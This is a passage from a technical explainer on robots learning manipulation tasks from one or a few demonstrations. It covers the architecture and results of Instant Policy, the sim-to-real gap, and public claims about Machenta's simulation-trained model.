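Both groups gained about 18 points, so the network must have learned something about RLBench as a whole rather than just memorising the 12 tasks. It may have learned how far to push. On tasks such as flipping a switch, the network trained only on pseudo-demonstrations often stopped in almost the right position, just before the switch flipped. With the added data, the success rate rose from 40% to 94% for flipping the switch and from 35% to 94% for sliding a buzzer, which was not in the added data. It stayed at about 41% for the lamp task.

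These 240 demonstrations came from the same simulator as the test, which is the most favourable case for added data. Even so, adding them helped more than making the network 50% larger.

Qian and colleagues provide another hint that the number of trajectories isn't the main constraint. They trained a network on only 100,000 pseudo-demonstrations, and it succeeded about 75% of the time on 12 RLBench tasks, against 72% for Instant Policy. The comparison is rough because their network takes colour images as input, while Instant Policy takes point clouds.

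For their tests on a real robot, they generated 3 million trajectories in Isaac Sim, a simulator that draws much more realistic pictures, and covered the objects with random textures. The next waypoint is already known in simulation, so the simulator can also draw what the cameras will see when the gripper gets there. With real recordings, somebody would first have to mark the important moments in each one. Training the network to predict both its movements and these future camera views raised average success on 16 real tasks from 65% to 79%.

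### Simulators that calculate physics

Other groups generate millions of training examples while still simulating physics. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, set in a collection of more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes. For each demonstration, a program chooses a task, such as putting one object into another, samples a grasp, checks that the movement is feasible and replans until it succeeds. It also varies the lighting, surfaces, friction and objects' inertia.

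The physics matters here because the resulting model, MolmoBot, follows written instructions. An instruction to put the apple in the bowl contains no information about how to hold an apple, so the model's weights must contain that knowledge, and a model that had learned impossible grasps would attempt them. Physics also lets the program produce real failures. Some recordings include a missed grasp and a second try, and training gives those retries three times the usual weight. Vosylius and Johns had to fake the same situation by flipping the gripper state.

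MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place attempts without training on any real robot data. The comparison model π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real recordings, succeeded in 39.2%. The simulated data accounts for only part of that lead. When the same team trained π0, the older design on which π0.5 builds, on its simulated data, it succeeded in 46.5%, so the choice of network made a difference of more than 30 points.

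The disadvantage is a narrow range of tasks. MolmoBot's data covers six kinds of task, and each needed a scripted planner that could perform it. A specialist version for opening doors grasped the handle in 4 of 9 real attempts and opened the door in 2, although hardware faults interfered. Pseudo-tasks need no planner, so Instant Policy's program can generate a new pseudo-task for every training example.

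*SimVLA* (2026) applies the physical approach to kitchens. Its program lays out five common types of kitchen and combines basic skills with motion planning to produce the robot's movements. It also uses the simulator's exact data on each scene to generate questions and answers about where objects are. After a first round of training, the policy acts in varied simulated kitchens, and these rollouts become further training data. Instant Policy's scenes would be of little use for this practice, because any object the gripper closes on moves with it.

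### Generating data after the demonstration

A program can also generate data for a single task after a person demonstrates it. In *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models*, Heppert, Nguyen and Valada (2026) start with one demonstration that a person performs with their own hands, and transfer the necessary information to a simulator. A programmed expert can then repeat the task there any number of times, and the researchers train a policy on the results. Across three tasks, this improved the average success rate by 26.6% over a recent alternative.

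Synthetic demonstrations can take very little computing time to generate. *DemoGen* (2025) reports 0.01 seconds for each one, so 700,000 would take about two hours. The method also worked with soft objects and liquids, and policies trained this way averaged a 74.6% success rate on eight real tasks.

Generating data for a known task also makes it easier to vary the objects sensibly. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) describes policies for tasks such as fastening screws and assembling parts, trained on 3,000 synthetic episodes with objects of many shapes. Instant Policy's program never varied the objects within a pseudo-task. The mug in trajectory 3 is always the mug from trajectories 1 and 2, so the data contains no examples in which a demonstration with one mug applies to a taller one.

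All three methods train a new policy for each task, which brings back the wait that in-context learning is meant to remove. A factory that changes its products twice a year might accept the wait, since the training data would cover its own bottle and box.

### What Machenta has said about its data

Koetsier writes that Machenta trains in simulation at a scale no human-led data collection could match, but does not give the number of trajectories, the model size or the amount of computing. A single laboratory's budget would be enough to reach such a scale, given what Vosylius and Johns did with one graphics card.

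Dina reports that Machenta claims to use no real-world data. The 2024 research did use some, as Vosylius and Johns trained Instant Policy a little more on a handful of real demonstrations before testing it on a real robot. Machenta's model also takes camera input. If that means colour images, its simulator has to render them realistically, as SynthICL's does, and each trajectory will take more computing than one from Instant Policy, whose simulator produces bare point clouds. The number of trajectories would be a poor guide to the model's ability. It would be more useful to know whether the simulated boxes have flaps that bend and whether a bottle can slip.

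## How a network turns one demonstration into movements

After training on pseudo-demonstrations, the network has to compare a recording from outside its training data with the scene in front of the robot and calculate a movement. Instant Policy, which Vosylius and Johns trained on pseudo-demonstrations, is the best public guide to how Machenta's model might do this.

### Why the output is a probability

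The formula a = π_θ(o, D) gives one movement for each situation, but often several would work. A cooking pot has two handles, and a robot could grasp either. If half the training examples show the left handle and half the right, a network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average, which is the middle of the pot.

Instant Policy instead learns a probability distribution over the next eight movements, given the current observation *o* and *N* demonstrations:

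p(a₁, …, a₈ | o, D₁, …, D_N).

The system samples a path from this distribution. The path might lead to the left handle or the right one, but should rarely lead between them. The robot moves, observes the scene again and samples a new path. Unlike the replay in MT3, this is closed-loop control, so if somebody nudges the pot during the approach, the next sample accounts for the pot's new position.

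Each movement shifts the end-effector by at most 1 cm, turns it by at most 3°, and commands the gripper to open or close. Eight movements therefore cover at most 8 cm. Vosylius and Johns first had the network predict waypoints further apart, but its predictions were imprecise.

### What the network receives

An observation records the gripper's pose, whether the gripper is open, and a point cloud of the relevant objects. The point cloud is segmented, meaning other software has already removed the table, the robot and unrelated objects. It contains shapes but no colours.

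A smaller network, called an encoder, condenses each cloud into 16 points spread over the objects. Each point comes with 512 numbers that describe the shape around it, such as a rim or a flat side. Vosylius and Johns trained the encoder beforehand with a second network, which used those numbers to predict whether a given position lay on the object's surface. It could only do so if the numbers described the shape well. When they trained the encoder from scratch with the rest of the system, the system didn't work at all.

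Six points fixed to the gripper represent its pose. Since the objects are also represented as sets of points, the network can relate the gripper to them directly.

A demonstration is a series of such observations. On the real robot, the system records ten a second, so 20 seconds of packing a bottle would give 200. The network receives only ten. Software keeps the first and last observations, those from every moment when the gripper opened or closed, and those from moments when it slowed down, since people tend to slow down at the important parts. It fills any remaining places with observations from in between.

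### Connecting the demonstration to the present

The system arranges all of this as a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. With two demonstrations, the graph holds 20 snapshots from them, one of the present, and eight showing where the gripper would be after each candidate movement. Each snapshot has 16 object nodes and six gripper nodes, for a total of 638 nodes.

Within a snapshot, links between the objects and the gripper record their relative positions. If the bottle and the gripper move together 30 cm to the left, this part of the graph stays the same. MT3's alignment formula relies on the same fact, but here the network has to learn how to use it. Other links trace the gripper's path through each demonstration, connect every demonstration snapshot to the present, and connect the present to the candidate movements.

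Information travels along these links by attention, a calculation that lets each node draw more on some neighbours than on others. Let *F*ᵢ be the list of numbers at node *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ the relative position stored on the link from node *j*. Each layer of the network replaces *F*ᵢ with

F′ᵢ = W₁Fᵢ + Σⱼ attᵢⱼ (W₂Fⱼ + W₅eᵢⱼ).

The *W*s are trained weights, and attᵢⱼ is the share of attention that goes to node *j*:

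attᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ [ (W₃Fᵢ)ᵀ(W₄Fⱼ + W₅eᵢⱼ) / √d ].

The expression in square brackets is a score for how relevant node *j* is to node *i*. Dividing by √d, where *d* is the length of the lists, keeps the scores in a sensible range, and the softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1.

For example, suppose the robot is just above a bottle and about to grasp it. A gripper node in the present snapshot has links to the start of a demonstration, the moment before the grasp and the moment of release, with scores of 0, 2 and 1. Softmax raises *e* ≈ 2.718 to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares of 9%, 67% and 24%. Most of the information then comes from the moment before the grasp, which matches the robot's current position. Vosylius and Johns plotted the real shares at two points in a task where the robot puts a phone on its base, and found that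 the network drew on the relevant part of the demonstration at both points.

Three networks turn the demonstrations into movements, working in sequence. The first passes information about the objects to the gripper nodes in each snapshot, the second passes information from the demonstrations to the present gripper, and the third passes it on to the candidate movements. A single larger network did much worse. A network whose graph linked every pair of nodes failed even on simple tasks, although in theory it could have learned to ignore the useless links. It might have done so with much more training, but Vosylius and Johns had only one graphics card to train on.

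### Removing noise from random movements

The network generates its movements with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. An image generator starts with random pixels and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. Instant Policy starts with eight random movements and removes the noise from them in the same way.

During training, the program adds random noise to the correct movements from a pseudo-demonstration and places the gripper points where the noisy movements would put them. The network has to predict the shift that would bring each point back to the right place. It can do so because the same graph contains the demonstrations and the objects. For example, if the noise has put the gripper 3 cm too far to the left of the bottle, the demonstrations show where it should have been.

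A number α describes how much of the correct position is left:

noisy position = √α × correct position + √(1 − α) × noise.

At α = 1 there is no noise, and at α = 0 there is nothing else. When the robot is at work, nobody knows the correct position, so the system starts from pure noise and raises α step by step. In each step the network predicts a clean position p̂ for every gripper point, and the point moves from p_old to

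p_new = √α_new · p̂ + √[(1 − α_new)/(1 − α_old)] · (p_old − √α_old · p̂).

Take one point and one direction. The point is at 3 cm, the network predicts that it belongs at 4 cm, and α rises from 0.25 to 0.64, so the noise falls. The first term is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. In the second, the square root is √(0.36/0.75) ≈ 0.693 and the bracket is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The new position is therefore

3.2 + 0.693 × 1 ≈ 3.89 cm.

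The bracket contains the noise in the old position, as estimated from the prediction, and the formula keeps a reduced amount of it. The network then makes a new prediction from the less noisy graph, say 4.1 cm. If this is the last step, α becomes 1, so the second term disappears and the point moves to 4.1 cm.

The network makes its first prediction from a graph in which the candidate movements are still random, so the prediction is rough and the network refines it in further steps. In simulated tests, using a single step lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points compared with the normal setting. Using two steps lowered it by 2 points, so the prediction needs little refinement.

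### From six moved points to one motion

The formula moves the gripper points one by one, and the predictions for them never agree perfectly. A metal gripper can't stretch to fit them all. The system therefore looks for the single rigid motion *T*, a shift and a turn, that brings the old points as close as possible to the new ones:

minimise Σᵢ |pᵢ,new − T pᵢ,old|².

A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the best *T* directly, without trial and error.

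In a flat example with two points, the fingertips start 8 cm apart, at (−4, 0) and (4, 0). The diffusion step moves them to (−4, 1) and (4.2, 1.4), which are 8.2 cm apart. The best rigid motion keeps the fingertips 8 cm apart. It moves their midpoint from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1.2) and turns the gripper 2.8° anticlockwise, so that the fingertips lie on the line between the two positions from the diffusion step.

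The system updates the candidate movement with *T*, rebuilds the graph and takes the next diffusion step. The command to open or close is a single number, so the diffusion formula can update it directly.

For each point on the gripper, the network separately predicts the shift caused by moving the whole gripper and the shift caused by turning it. If it predicted them together, a large movement could obscure a small turn, and the network would learn one of them badly. For a plug and a socket, the small turn may matter most.

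### Results in simulation

In the RLBench tests, Vosylius and Johns gave the network two demonstrations of each of the 24 tasks. The objects were in new positions in every rollout, and the simulator supplied perfect segmentation.

The Instant Policy paper compares its network with three other designs that also take demonstrations as input. BC-Z compresses the demonstrations into a single summary, which the network combines with the current observation. Vid2Robot uses attention to relate the demonstrations to the current observation. The third design resembles the language model GPT-2 and predicts the robot's next action in a trajectory as GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text. All three used the same shape encoder and training data as Instant Policy and had about the same number of weights.

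| Average success rate | Instant Policy | BC-Z | Vid2Robot | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-demonstrations only, all 24 tasks | 71% | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| With RLBench demonstrations added, the 12 tasks in the added data | 97% | 59% | 60% | 65% |
| With RLBench demonstrations added, the 12 other tasks | 82% | 43% | 37% | 31% |

Since the data was the same, the design of the network must explain most of the gap. Adding the RLBench demonstrations helped Instant Policy equally on tasks that were in the added data and tasks that were not. The GPT-2 design gained about 24 points on the first group and only about 3 on the second, so it seems to have mostly learned the particular tasks in that data.

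The rivals were at a disadvantage, though. Vosylius and Johns had to rebuild them to work with point clouds and remove the parts that learn from written descriptions, because pseudo-demonstrations have none. The original systems might do better with the data they were designed for. Even so, at least one rival beat Instant Policy on 5 of the 24 tasks when all of them had trained only on pseudo-demonstrations. Vid2Robot, for example, pushed a button successfully 85% of the time, against 60% for Instant Policy.

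Vosylius and Johns also changed one setting at a time to see how it affected performance. The table gives the change in average success on the 24 tasks compared with the normal version, apparently in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| One demonstration instead of two | −12 |
| Three demonstrations | +2 |
| Four demonstrations | −1 |
| Five snapshots per demonstration instead of ten | −26 |
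| Only the final snapshot of each demonstration | −71 |
| Predicting one movement at a time instead of eight | −52 |
| Predicting 16 movements | −4 |
| No diffusion | −29 |
| Shift and turn not separated | −15 |

The normal version succeeded 71% of the time, so with only the final snapshot it presumably never succeeded. A picture of a closed jar doesn't show how to close it. A person who has closed many jars could guess, but the network has no other source for that knowledge.

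With one demonstration, the success rate falls to about 59%, which matters for Machenta because its central claim is that one is enough. A second demonstration probably helps by ruling out coincidences. Suppose a person releases a bottle 5 cm to the left of a box's centre and 35 cm from where the bottle started. Either distance could be the one to copy. If the box is in a different place in the second demonstration, and the person releases the bottle 5 cm to the left of the box's centre again but 50 cm from where the bottle started, only the 5 cm distance fits both recordings.

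It is harder to explain why the robot performs worse when the network predicts one movement at a time. Vosylius and Johns say only that predicting several helps. One possible reason is that a robot planning a single centimetre at a time can keep switching between targets, such as the two handles of the pot.

Many failures came from tasks that needed high precision. The network opened a microwave only 23% of the time, because the handle sometimes slipped out of the gripper. It put an umbrella in a rack only 31% of the time, because the umbrella sometimes flew off on contact. Vosylius and Johns partly blame the simulator's inaccurate physics.

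### Tests on a real robot

For the real tests, Vosylius and Johns used one arm with a two-fingered gripper and two fixed depth cameras. They demonstrated each task by guiding the arm by hand, normally twice. They had already briefly trained the network on real demonstrations of other tasks, which adapted it to noisy point clouds.

Instant Policy succeeded in 142 of 160 attempts, or 89%, across 16 everyday tasks with 10 attempts each. The three rival designs succeeded in 34% to 41%. Instant Policy stacked bowls, put a kettle on a stove and turned a tap in either direction every time. It flipped a bottle and hung up a cable 7 times in 10, and pushed cans together 5 times in 10. All four networks picked up a kettle in every attempt, so that task was too easy to show a difference between them.

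The average is fairly reliable, but the figures for single tasks are not, because a robot with a true success rate of 70% will occasionally succeed ten times in a row.

The 89% result and MT3's 78% on a thousand tasks don't show which method would do better on the same test, because the conditions differed. MT3 had one demonstration per task, had to pick the right recording from a large collection, and worked among unrelated objects in changing light.

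The most common cause of failure was the segmentation software. On the real robot, one program outlined the objects at the start and another tracked them afterward. When the arm or another object blocked the view, the tracker could lose a target or mistake part of the robot or the table for one. The robot then made irrelevant movements, and might reach for nothing, because the network was responding correctly to a bad point cloud.

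The quality of the demonstrations also made a large difference. If the person hesitated or wandered on the way to the object, the robot sometimes stalled or swung back and forth between two positions. Machenta says its users need no engineering knowledge, but if its model has inherited this weakness, they may need some practice at giving clean demonstrations.

### Objects with a different shape

In those 16 tasks, the robot handled the same objects as in the demonstrations. In another experiment, Vosylius and Johns demonstrated each task with some objects and tested the robot with others of the same kind, such as a new mug. Each additional demonstration used a different set of objects. The robot had ten attempts at each task for each number of demonstrations.

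| Demonstrations | Open a box | Fold in half | Put a mug on a plate | Unplug a charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 85% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 90% |

In the simulated tests, a third and fourth demonstration with the same objects made almost no difference, so the improvement here probably comes from the variety of objects. Demonstrations with three different boxes let the network identify which part of a box matters for opening it, even though the objects never varied within a pseudo-task during training.

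After a single demonstration, the robot sometimes copied the recorded motion without achieving anything. Vosylius and Johns add that the mug task was so forgiving that the robot could often complete it without really adapting to the new shape. Excluding that task, the average after one demonstration would be 30%.

These figures matter less than the ones for familiar objects if a factory always packs the same bottle. A warehouse that handles a hundred kinds of bottle would want to show the robot several of them. Four demonstrations may take only a few minutes, which is still far quicker than behavioural cloning.

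### Showing the task by hand or describing it

In principle, people can also demonstrate a task to Instant Policy with their own hands, because segmentation removes the robot from the point cloud. The network only needs the gripper's position and whether it was open, and a hand can stand in for the gripper.

Vosylius and Johns used software that finds the joints of a hand in a camera image. They used the midpoint between the thumb and index finger as the gripper's position, and a point on the palm to estimate its orientation. They say the robot did about as well on simple tasks such as pick-and-place as it did after guided demonstrations, but they give no success rates. On harder tasks, this rough conversion caused the robot to miss the right spot or close the gripper at the wrong moment.

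Vosylius and Johns also replaced the demonstration with a written description. Everything the network extracts from the demonstrations passes through the six gripper nodes of the present snapshot before it reaches the candidate movements, so they trained another network to fill those nodes with similar numbers, using only the scene and a sentence about the task. They left the part that calculates movements unchanged. The training took only a small set of recordings with written labels, many of them from the earlier experiments.

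The robot completed some tasks from the description alone. In other attempts it made the right kind of motion, such as a push, in the wrong place. The point clouds record the shapes of objects but don't identify them, so the network had little to connect the word "lid" with the lid on the table.

### What the network has no way of knowing

Besides limiting language, the missing colours prevent Vosylius and Johns' network from telling a red can from a blue one of the same shape, even if an operator demonstrates putting them in different boxes. The two researchers suggest adding features from vision models that recognise objects in images.

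The network also has no memory of what the robot has just done. It infers how far the task has progressed from the present scene alone, which is usually enough, since a bottle in the gripper means that the grasp is over. But the present scene can be ambiguous when the robot has to press a button and then draw back. The gripper is in the same pose above the button just before and just after the press, but it should move down in the first case and up in the second. Vosylius and Johns think that such ambiguity explains some of the stalling and swinging they saw in simulation, and that adding past observations to the graph might fix it. The problem would be worst in long tasks, such as packing twelve bottles into a closed-off crate, where the robot can't see how many are already inside.

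The network specifies only where the gripper should go, and other software has to find joint angles that put it there. The network has no information about the arm's elbow, so it can't account for the elbow knocking over a bottle.

All of these results come from the network's own inventors. The later comparison by Qian and colleagues isn't independent either, because Johns was a co-author.

### What is public about Machenta's model

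Machenta does not appear to have published a technical report on its Vision-Demo-Action model. Public information about the model comes from the company, its university and its investors, mostly through the press.

Creandum calls Machenta's model the first robot foundation model that has learned to learn new tasks instantly from a single demonstration, trained entirely in simulation. A foundation model is a large, general model that people can use for many tasks. The claim to be first depends on the combination of these features, because other models already learn from one demonstration. *See Once, Then Act*, a December 2025 paper, describes a model that acts after watching one video of an expert, with no additional training. That model builds on a vision-language model, though, so it doesn't rely on simulation alone.

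*Machenta* (Rob, 2026), an article on the Russian-language site Eclibra, gives the most concrete account of a test. In May 2026, Creandum's team visited the London laboratory with three baseball caps, a roll of paper and a Chinese lucky cat. The robot repeated a task after seeing it demonstrated once. When the objects were moved, it carried on without retraining or an operator's help.

The result is more convincing because the visitors brought their own objects, so Machenta's engineers could not have prepared the model for that particular cat. But the article doesn't specify the task, how many attempts the robot made, or when the objects moved. If they moved between attempts, MT3 could probably have coped as well. If they moved while the robot was reaching for them, the robot must have corrected its path from fresh observations, which replay can't do. The article is weak evidence because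 Eclibra labels its author an AI agent and it seems to rely on Creandum, which later invested.

The table sorts what is known about the model by where it comes from.

| Aspect | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera images and one demonstration | Reported by Rob and Koetsier |
| Learning a task | In-context, with no further training | Reported by Koetsier and Dina |
| Training data | Entirely simulated | Johns, quoted by Dina |
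| Control | Closed-loop | Reported by Rob |
| Tasks | Packing, tidying and assembly | Company claims in Carrillo and Koetsier |
| Robots | Several types, including humanoids | Company claims in Carrillo and Koetsier |
| Form of the output | Probably movements of the end-effector | Inferred from Instant Policy |
| Source of the trajectories | Probably a more realistic version of pseudo-demonstrations | Inferred from the founders' papers |
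| Architecture and number of weights | Undisclosed | |
| Success rates | Undisclosed | |
| Test conditions, including how much objects differ from the demonstration | Undisclosed | |

If the model does output end-effector movements, the claim about several types of robot becomes easier to believe. "Move the gripper 1 cm forward" means the same for a short arm as for a long one, and each robot's software can work out the joint angles. Humanoids would need more than this, because Instant Policy controls a single gripper, while a humanoid has two hands to coordinate, often with more than two fingers each.

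Assembly would also be an advance if it means fitting parts together, because Vosylius and Johns wrote that Instant Policy lacked the precision for very tight tolerances. But "assembly" could just as well mean stacking one part loosely on another.

It is hard to guess how much of Instant Policy's design Machenta has kept. The graph made good use of a small training budget, partly by ruling out links that Vosylius and Johns knew to be useless. Machenta can afford far more computing, and it may have found that a simpler network learns those restrictions by itself. Using camera images would also be a reason to change the design, since the published graph does not represent colour.

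## Moving from simulation to real robots

Whatever design Machenta has chosen, its network trains on virtual objects and then has to handle real ones. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the sim-to-real gap by what happens after a command. Let *x* be the state of the robot and the objects, and *u* the command. A simulator calculates

x_next = f_sim(x, u, e),

where *e* stands for settings such as mass. In reality,

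x_next = f_real(x, u),

and nobody gets to choose the settings. The gap is the difference between the two results.

Small differences between the simulated and real robot add up. Suppose a command to move 1 cm moves the simulated gripper exactly 1 cm but the real one only 0.95 cm, because of slack in its gears. After 40 commands of open-loop replay, the real gripper is 2 cm short of the bottle. A closed-loop policy uses a new camera image to measure the remaining 2 cm and moves the gripper twice more, which leaves it 0.1 cm short. This correction works without anyone measuring the slack in the gears, but it doesn't help if the gripper has already knocked the bottle over or if the camera shows the bottle in the wrong place.

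### Appearance and sensor noise

A policy receives only sensor readings, not *x* itself, so the Stanford definition covers only part of the problem. *Fifty Failures a Day*, a July 2026 essay, divides the gap into three parts, starting with perception. A virtual cardboard box may have plain brown sides under even light, while a real one has tape, creases and the shadow of the robot's arm. A network trained only on virtual boxes may rely on details that real boxes lack.

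One remedy is to randomise the textures and lighting in simulation so heavily that a real box looks like one more variation. Qian and colleagues covered their simulated objects with random textures for this reason. Another remedy is to discard colour and use a depth camera. Instant Policy uses segmented point clouds, which contain no shadows, tape or background.

However, depth cameras also make errors. Heppert and colleagues tested Real2Gen, their method of turning one human demonstration into simulated training data, on a real arm. When the arm had to put a sponge on a tray, its most common failure was missing the sponge by a few centimetres because the depth readings became inaccurate at close range. This happened even though the team already discarded some readings closer than 5 cm. Closed-loop control helps little because each new observation can contain the same error.

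Instant Policy's results on a real robot don't show how well training in simulation alone would have transferred, because the network had also trained briefly on real, noisy point clouds.

### Contact and friction

Suppose a robot lifts a half-kilogram bottle between two fingers. The bottle weighs about 4.9 newtons, and friction on both sides has to carry that weight. If μ is the coefficient of friction and *N* the force with which each finger presses, the bottle stays in place when

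2μN ≥ 4.9.

If the simulated friction coefficient μ is 0.5, a force of 4.9 newtons is enough to hold the bottle, so a policy might learn to press with 6. If the real plastic is smoother and μ is 0.3, the robot needs 8.2 newtons, so the bottle slips when it presses with 6.

Engineers can randomise friction too. If the friction coefficient μ goes as low as 0.2 during training, the policy has to learn to press with more than 12 newtons to be safe, which might crush a paper cup. Engineers can instead measure the real coefficient and set the simulator to match, here 0.3. This allows a gentler grip, but they have to repeat the measurement for other materials.

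In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of calibration for a harder task, pushing a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Reinforcement learning makes errors in simulated contact more dangerous, because the policy may find a trick that works only when the simulator is wrong.

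ConCent starts with one real demonstration, which a depth camera records. The software represents each object as a cluster of small spheres and replays the robot's recorded actions in simulation. It then adjusts the spheres near the points of contact until the virtual block moves as much like the real one as possible. If *C* describes the spheres, *V*ₜ is the observed point cloud at time *t*, and *f* is the simulator's prediction from the actions so far, the software looks for the *C* that minimises

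Σₜ distance(Vₜ, f(a₁, …, aₜ; C)).

Next, it replays the demonstration with the fitted spheres and records what touches what, and in which order. The gripper touches the block, which then touches the box around the hole and finally the hole's inner wall. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for reproducing these contacts, so contacts that never happened in reality add little to its reward.

Kim and colleagues tested the result on a real robot from 20 starting positions, with and without each part of the method. All four versions used the same policy to pick up and align the block, and that policy succeeded every time. The table gives successful insertions out of 20.

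| | Fitted contact shapes | Unfitted shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the demonstrated contacts | 16 | 4 |
| Hand-designed reward | 10 | 6 |

The reward for contacts seems to help only if the simulated shapes are right. With 20 attempts per version, the difference between 16 and 10 could be partly luck, but the difference between 16 and 4 is too large for that. The fitting reduced the average error in the simulated block's position during insertion only from 13.1 mm to 9.1 mm, which is still several times the play in the hole. The policy may work anyway because the fitting improves the simulated contact between block and rim, which matters more here than the block's exact position on the table.

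So far, Kim and colleagues have demonstrated the method on only one task with one rigid block. They haven't shown that it works for soft objects or for assembly in several steps.

### Delays and differences between robots

Many simulations pause while the neural network calculates the next movement, but a real arm keeps moving. Humanoid's *KinetIQ* describes the software behind the British company's robots, including a model with three billion weights that takes about 34 milliseconds per calculation on a data-centre chip. An arm moving at 25 cm per second travels nearly 1 cm in that time. Camera and connection delays add to this, so the new plan may start from a position the arm has already left.

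Humanoid gives its model an extra input, the movements that the arm will make while the model is calculating its next ones, and trains it to continue smoothly from there. It varies the number of these movements in training so that the model can work with both short and long delays. A company that trains in simulation could do the same, since a program can add any delay to simulated data.

Motors also have limits. When Humanoid ran a policy faster, the arms sped up but the grippers couldn't, because they were already closing at top speed. An arm could start to pull away before its gripper had hold of the object. A simulator with a gripper that closes instantly could teach a policy the same mistake.

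Even two robots of the same model aren't identical. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, dealt with this by training its walking policy on thousands of virtual robots, each with slightly different physical properties. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (Figure, 2025) reports that the policy then worked on real robots without further tuning, helped by rapid feedback on the forces in the joints. The company Humanoid instead measured its two-legged robot carefully, matched the simulator to it and deliberately randomised less, which it says makes the walking less cautious. Both approaches evidently work for walking.

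Moving a policy between different types of robot requires another method. The company Humanoid has a manipulation model that outputs target poses, such as those of the end-effectors, and conventional software converts them into joint angles. Humanoid uses the same upper-body software on its wheeled and two-legged robots, so a policy for handling objects can move from one to the other. Machenta may use a similar approach.

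### Working from camera images

A network trained on simulated colour images is harder to transfer to a real robot than one trained on segmented point clouds. Switching on a lamp beside the robot changes nearly every pixel in an image but doesn't move the points on a mug's surface. A single image also doesn't measure distance. A mug 8 cm wide and 80 cm away looks as wide as one 7.2 cm wide and 72 cm away, so the network has to judge distance from other clues or a second camera. It must also learn to ignore the background, which segmentation would have removed.

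Segmentation makes a system look less dependent on real pictures than it is. Instant Policy uses separate programs to cut out the objects, and such programs generally learn from large collections of real photographs. Johns's statement that Machenta uses no real pixels is therefore stronger if it covers everything between the camera and the gripper. It would then also rule out the common practice of starting from a vision network that someone else trained on internet pictures. If he meant only robot data, the claim is still notable, but other groups have done the same.

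The most relevant evidence comes from Qian and colleagues, because their network takes colour images and learns in context. After training in simulation, it averaged 79% success on real tasks. MolmoBot, the instruction-following model, reached about the same rate in real pick-and-place without any real robot data. It probably benefited from real images, however, since models that follow written instructions usually build on networks trained on images and text from the internet.

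ConCent also ends with a policy that works from camera images. The reinforcement-learning policy uses exact object positions, which only the simulator can supply, so Kim and colleagues record its simulated rollouts and train a second, camera-based model to copy them. To make the simulated images realistic, they reconstruct the objects in 3D and use a generative network to draw the robot and background, including shadows and bending cables. Those steps presumably need real images of the workbench. The 16 successes out of 20 therefore show that a policy can learn precise insertion from simulated practice, but not that it can do so without real images.

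There is fairly good evidence that image-based policies can learn everyday manipulation from simulated robot data, and they succeeded about 80% of the time in their developers' own tests. There is much less evidence that they can do this without real images anywhere in the system.

### One general model or a simulation for each task

Machenta says it trains one model in advance and never builds a simulation of the customer's task. Real2Gen instead builds a simulation of each task and trains a model in it. A depth camera films a person doing the task once, and software extracts the objects and the path the person moved them along. A generative model then turns a picture of each object into several 3D models, and other software matches them to the video to correct their size and orientation.

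A virtual arm repeats the task in simulation with these objects in random positions. Heppert and colleagues kept 800 successful attempts per task and trained a policy on them, using point clouds from two cameras. The physics was crude; by default, every object, including the sponge, had the density of water.

The published gain of 26.6 percentage points comes from a comparison in simulation, although the human demonstrations were real. The table adds the results on the real robot, where the team didn't run the alternative method, DITTO.

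| Task | DITTO, simulated | Real2Gen, simulated | Real2Gen, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge on a tray | 6.3% | 41.3% | 64% in easy layouts, 30% in hard ones |
| Put a can on a tray | 26.0% | 46.3% | 21% |
| Stand a paper roll upright | 0.3% | 25.0% | 24% |
| Average | 10.9% | 37.5% | 30% of all 92 rollouts |

The average for the real robot is calculated from the published percentages and numbers of attempts. Heppert and colleagues acknowledge that DITTO was at a disadvantage because it was designed to handle the same object as in the demonstration, and the test used different ones. Real2Gen's success rate was more than three times DITTO's. But Real2Gen still failed in most attempts, both in simulation and on the real robot, so the sim-to-real gap can't be the only problem.

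The process also needs some human help. The team checked the generated objects by hand. In a separate test, only 45% of generated objects, and 18% of trays, had the right alignment and looked like the intended object. As with Instant Policy, variety seems to matter more than quantity. Going from 600 to 800 simulated demonstrations added 1.1 points to the success rate, while going from three to five object models added 5.2.

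Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulation is often laborious, especially one that captures the properties success depends on. Some companies build simulations as a service. Antioch, a New York startup, simulates its customers' machines and calibrates the simulations against real data, according to The Next Web's *Antioch raises $32m to test robots in simulation before they touch hardware*. The article adds that simulators built by hand have trouble modeling soft objects and contact, and that Antioch uses real data to learn the parts that are hard to program.

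AI coding agents could make such simulations much cheaper. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research in which agents set up the simulated environment and write the reward for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. An agent can produce dozens of differently shaped boxes and rewrite the reward whenever the arm fails. O'Shei objects that the robot then adapts to the simulator's assumptions instead of to real friction and sensor noise, so engineers still have to test it on hardware.

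If agents take over this work, Machenta will lose part of its advantage over task-specific simulation. The customer would still have to wait for training, but might not need a specialist. A task-specific simulation can also match the customer's own objects, which in ConCent raised the number of successes from 4 to 16. A single model trained in advance has to rely on varied training data and closed-loop correction to handle unknown friction and stiffness. That is probably enough for packing a box, but less likely to be enough for precise insertion.

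In principle, a model that learns in context could calibrate itself from the demonstration. If the recording shows a box flap springing back, the network could infer that the flap is stiff and push harder when it attempts the task. It could learn this only if the simulated flaps in its training data varied in stiffness and moved accordingly, and the simulated objects used to train Instant Policy did neither.

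### What Humanoid's robot learned in two days

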